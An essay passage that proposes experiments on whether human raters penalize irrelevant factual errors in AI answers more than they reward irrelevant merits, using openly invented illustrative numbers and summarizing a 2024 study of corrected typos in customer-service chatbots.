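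Researchers could test this by comparing ratings of two answers that explain how to repot an orchid. One would give the wrong century for the plant's arrival in Europe, and the other would have a correct remark of the same length. One group of raters would learn only of the error. A second would also learn that a fact-checker had confirmed every other claim, and a third would learn all of this and that the date made no difference to the plant. A fourth would get the same information as the third but see a version of the flawed answer that goes on to correct the error.

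Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer with the error loses 75%, 66%, 60% and 55% of comparisons in the four groups. In log-odds, the penalty for the error falls from 1.10 to 0.66, 0.41 and 0.20, so less than a fifth of it remains unexplained. The researchers would need about 800 judgments in the last group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% loss rate from an even split.

They would also need a merit that had lost its relevance. An answer could offer a clever shortcut, then explain that it doesn't work for this kind of orchid. If raters rewarded that answer for the shortcut as much as they penalized the other one for the corrected date, irrelevant details would influence them equally in both directions, and there would be no negativity asymmetry.

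No published study seems to have done all this with AI responses. The closest is *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024), a study of typing errors in customer service chats. In one experiment, 518 people chatted with a program that made two typos and corrected them, made the same typos without correcting them, or made none. They rated how human it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.07 with corrected typos, 3.50 with uncorrected ones and 3.45 with none.

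In another experiment, 386 people watched an agent greet a customer, and some of them knew that the agent was a chatbot. On average, people expected more help from an agent that corrected a typo than from one that made none (4.59 against 4.10), and knowing that it was a chatbot didn't significantly change the difference. In an earlier live chat, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and it wasn't statistically significant. But in a pilot survey, people predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typos (3.80 against 5.76). What people say about flaws in general may therefore be a poor guide to how they react to them.

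These results are evidence against an automatic penalty for every flaw, but they don't rule out a bias. Bluvstein and colleagues think that a correction signals an attentive mind, so correcting the typo may have raised ratings enough to hide a penalty for making it. Participants also rated an agent rather than the quality of an answer, and 38% of those who saw uncorrected typos failed the question about which typo the agent had made. The researchers didn't test factual errors. A future study could add an agent that replaces one correct word with another, such as "assist" with "help". If people rated that agent above one that corrected a typo, this would suggest that typos lower ratings even after they are corrected.
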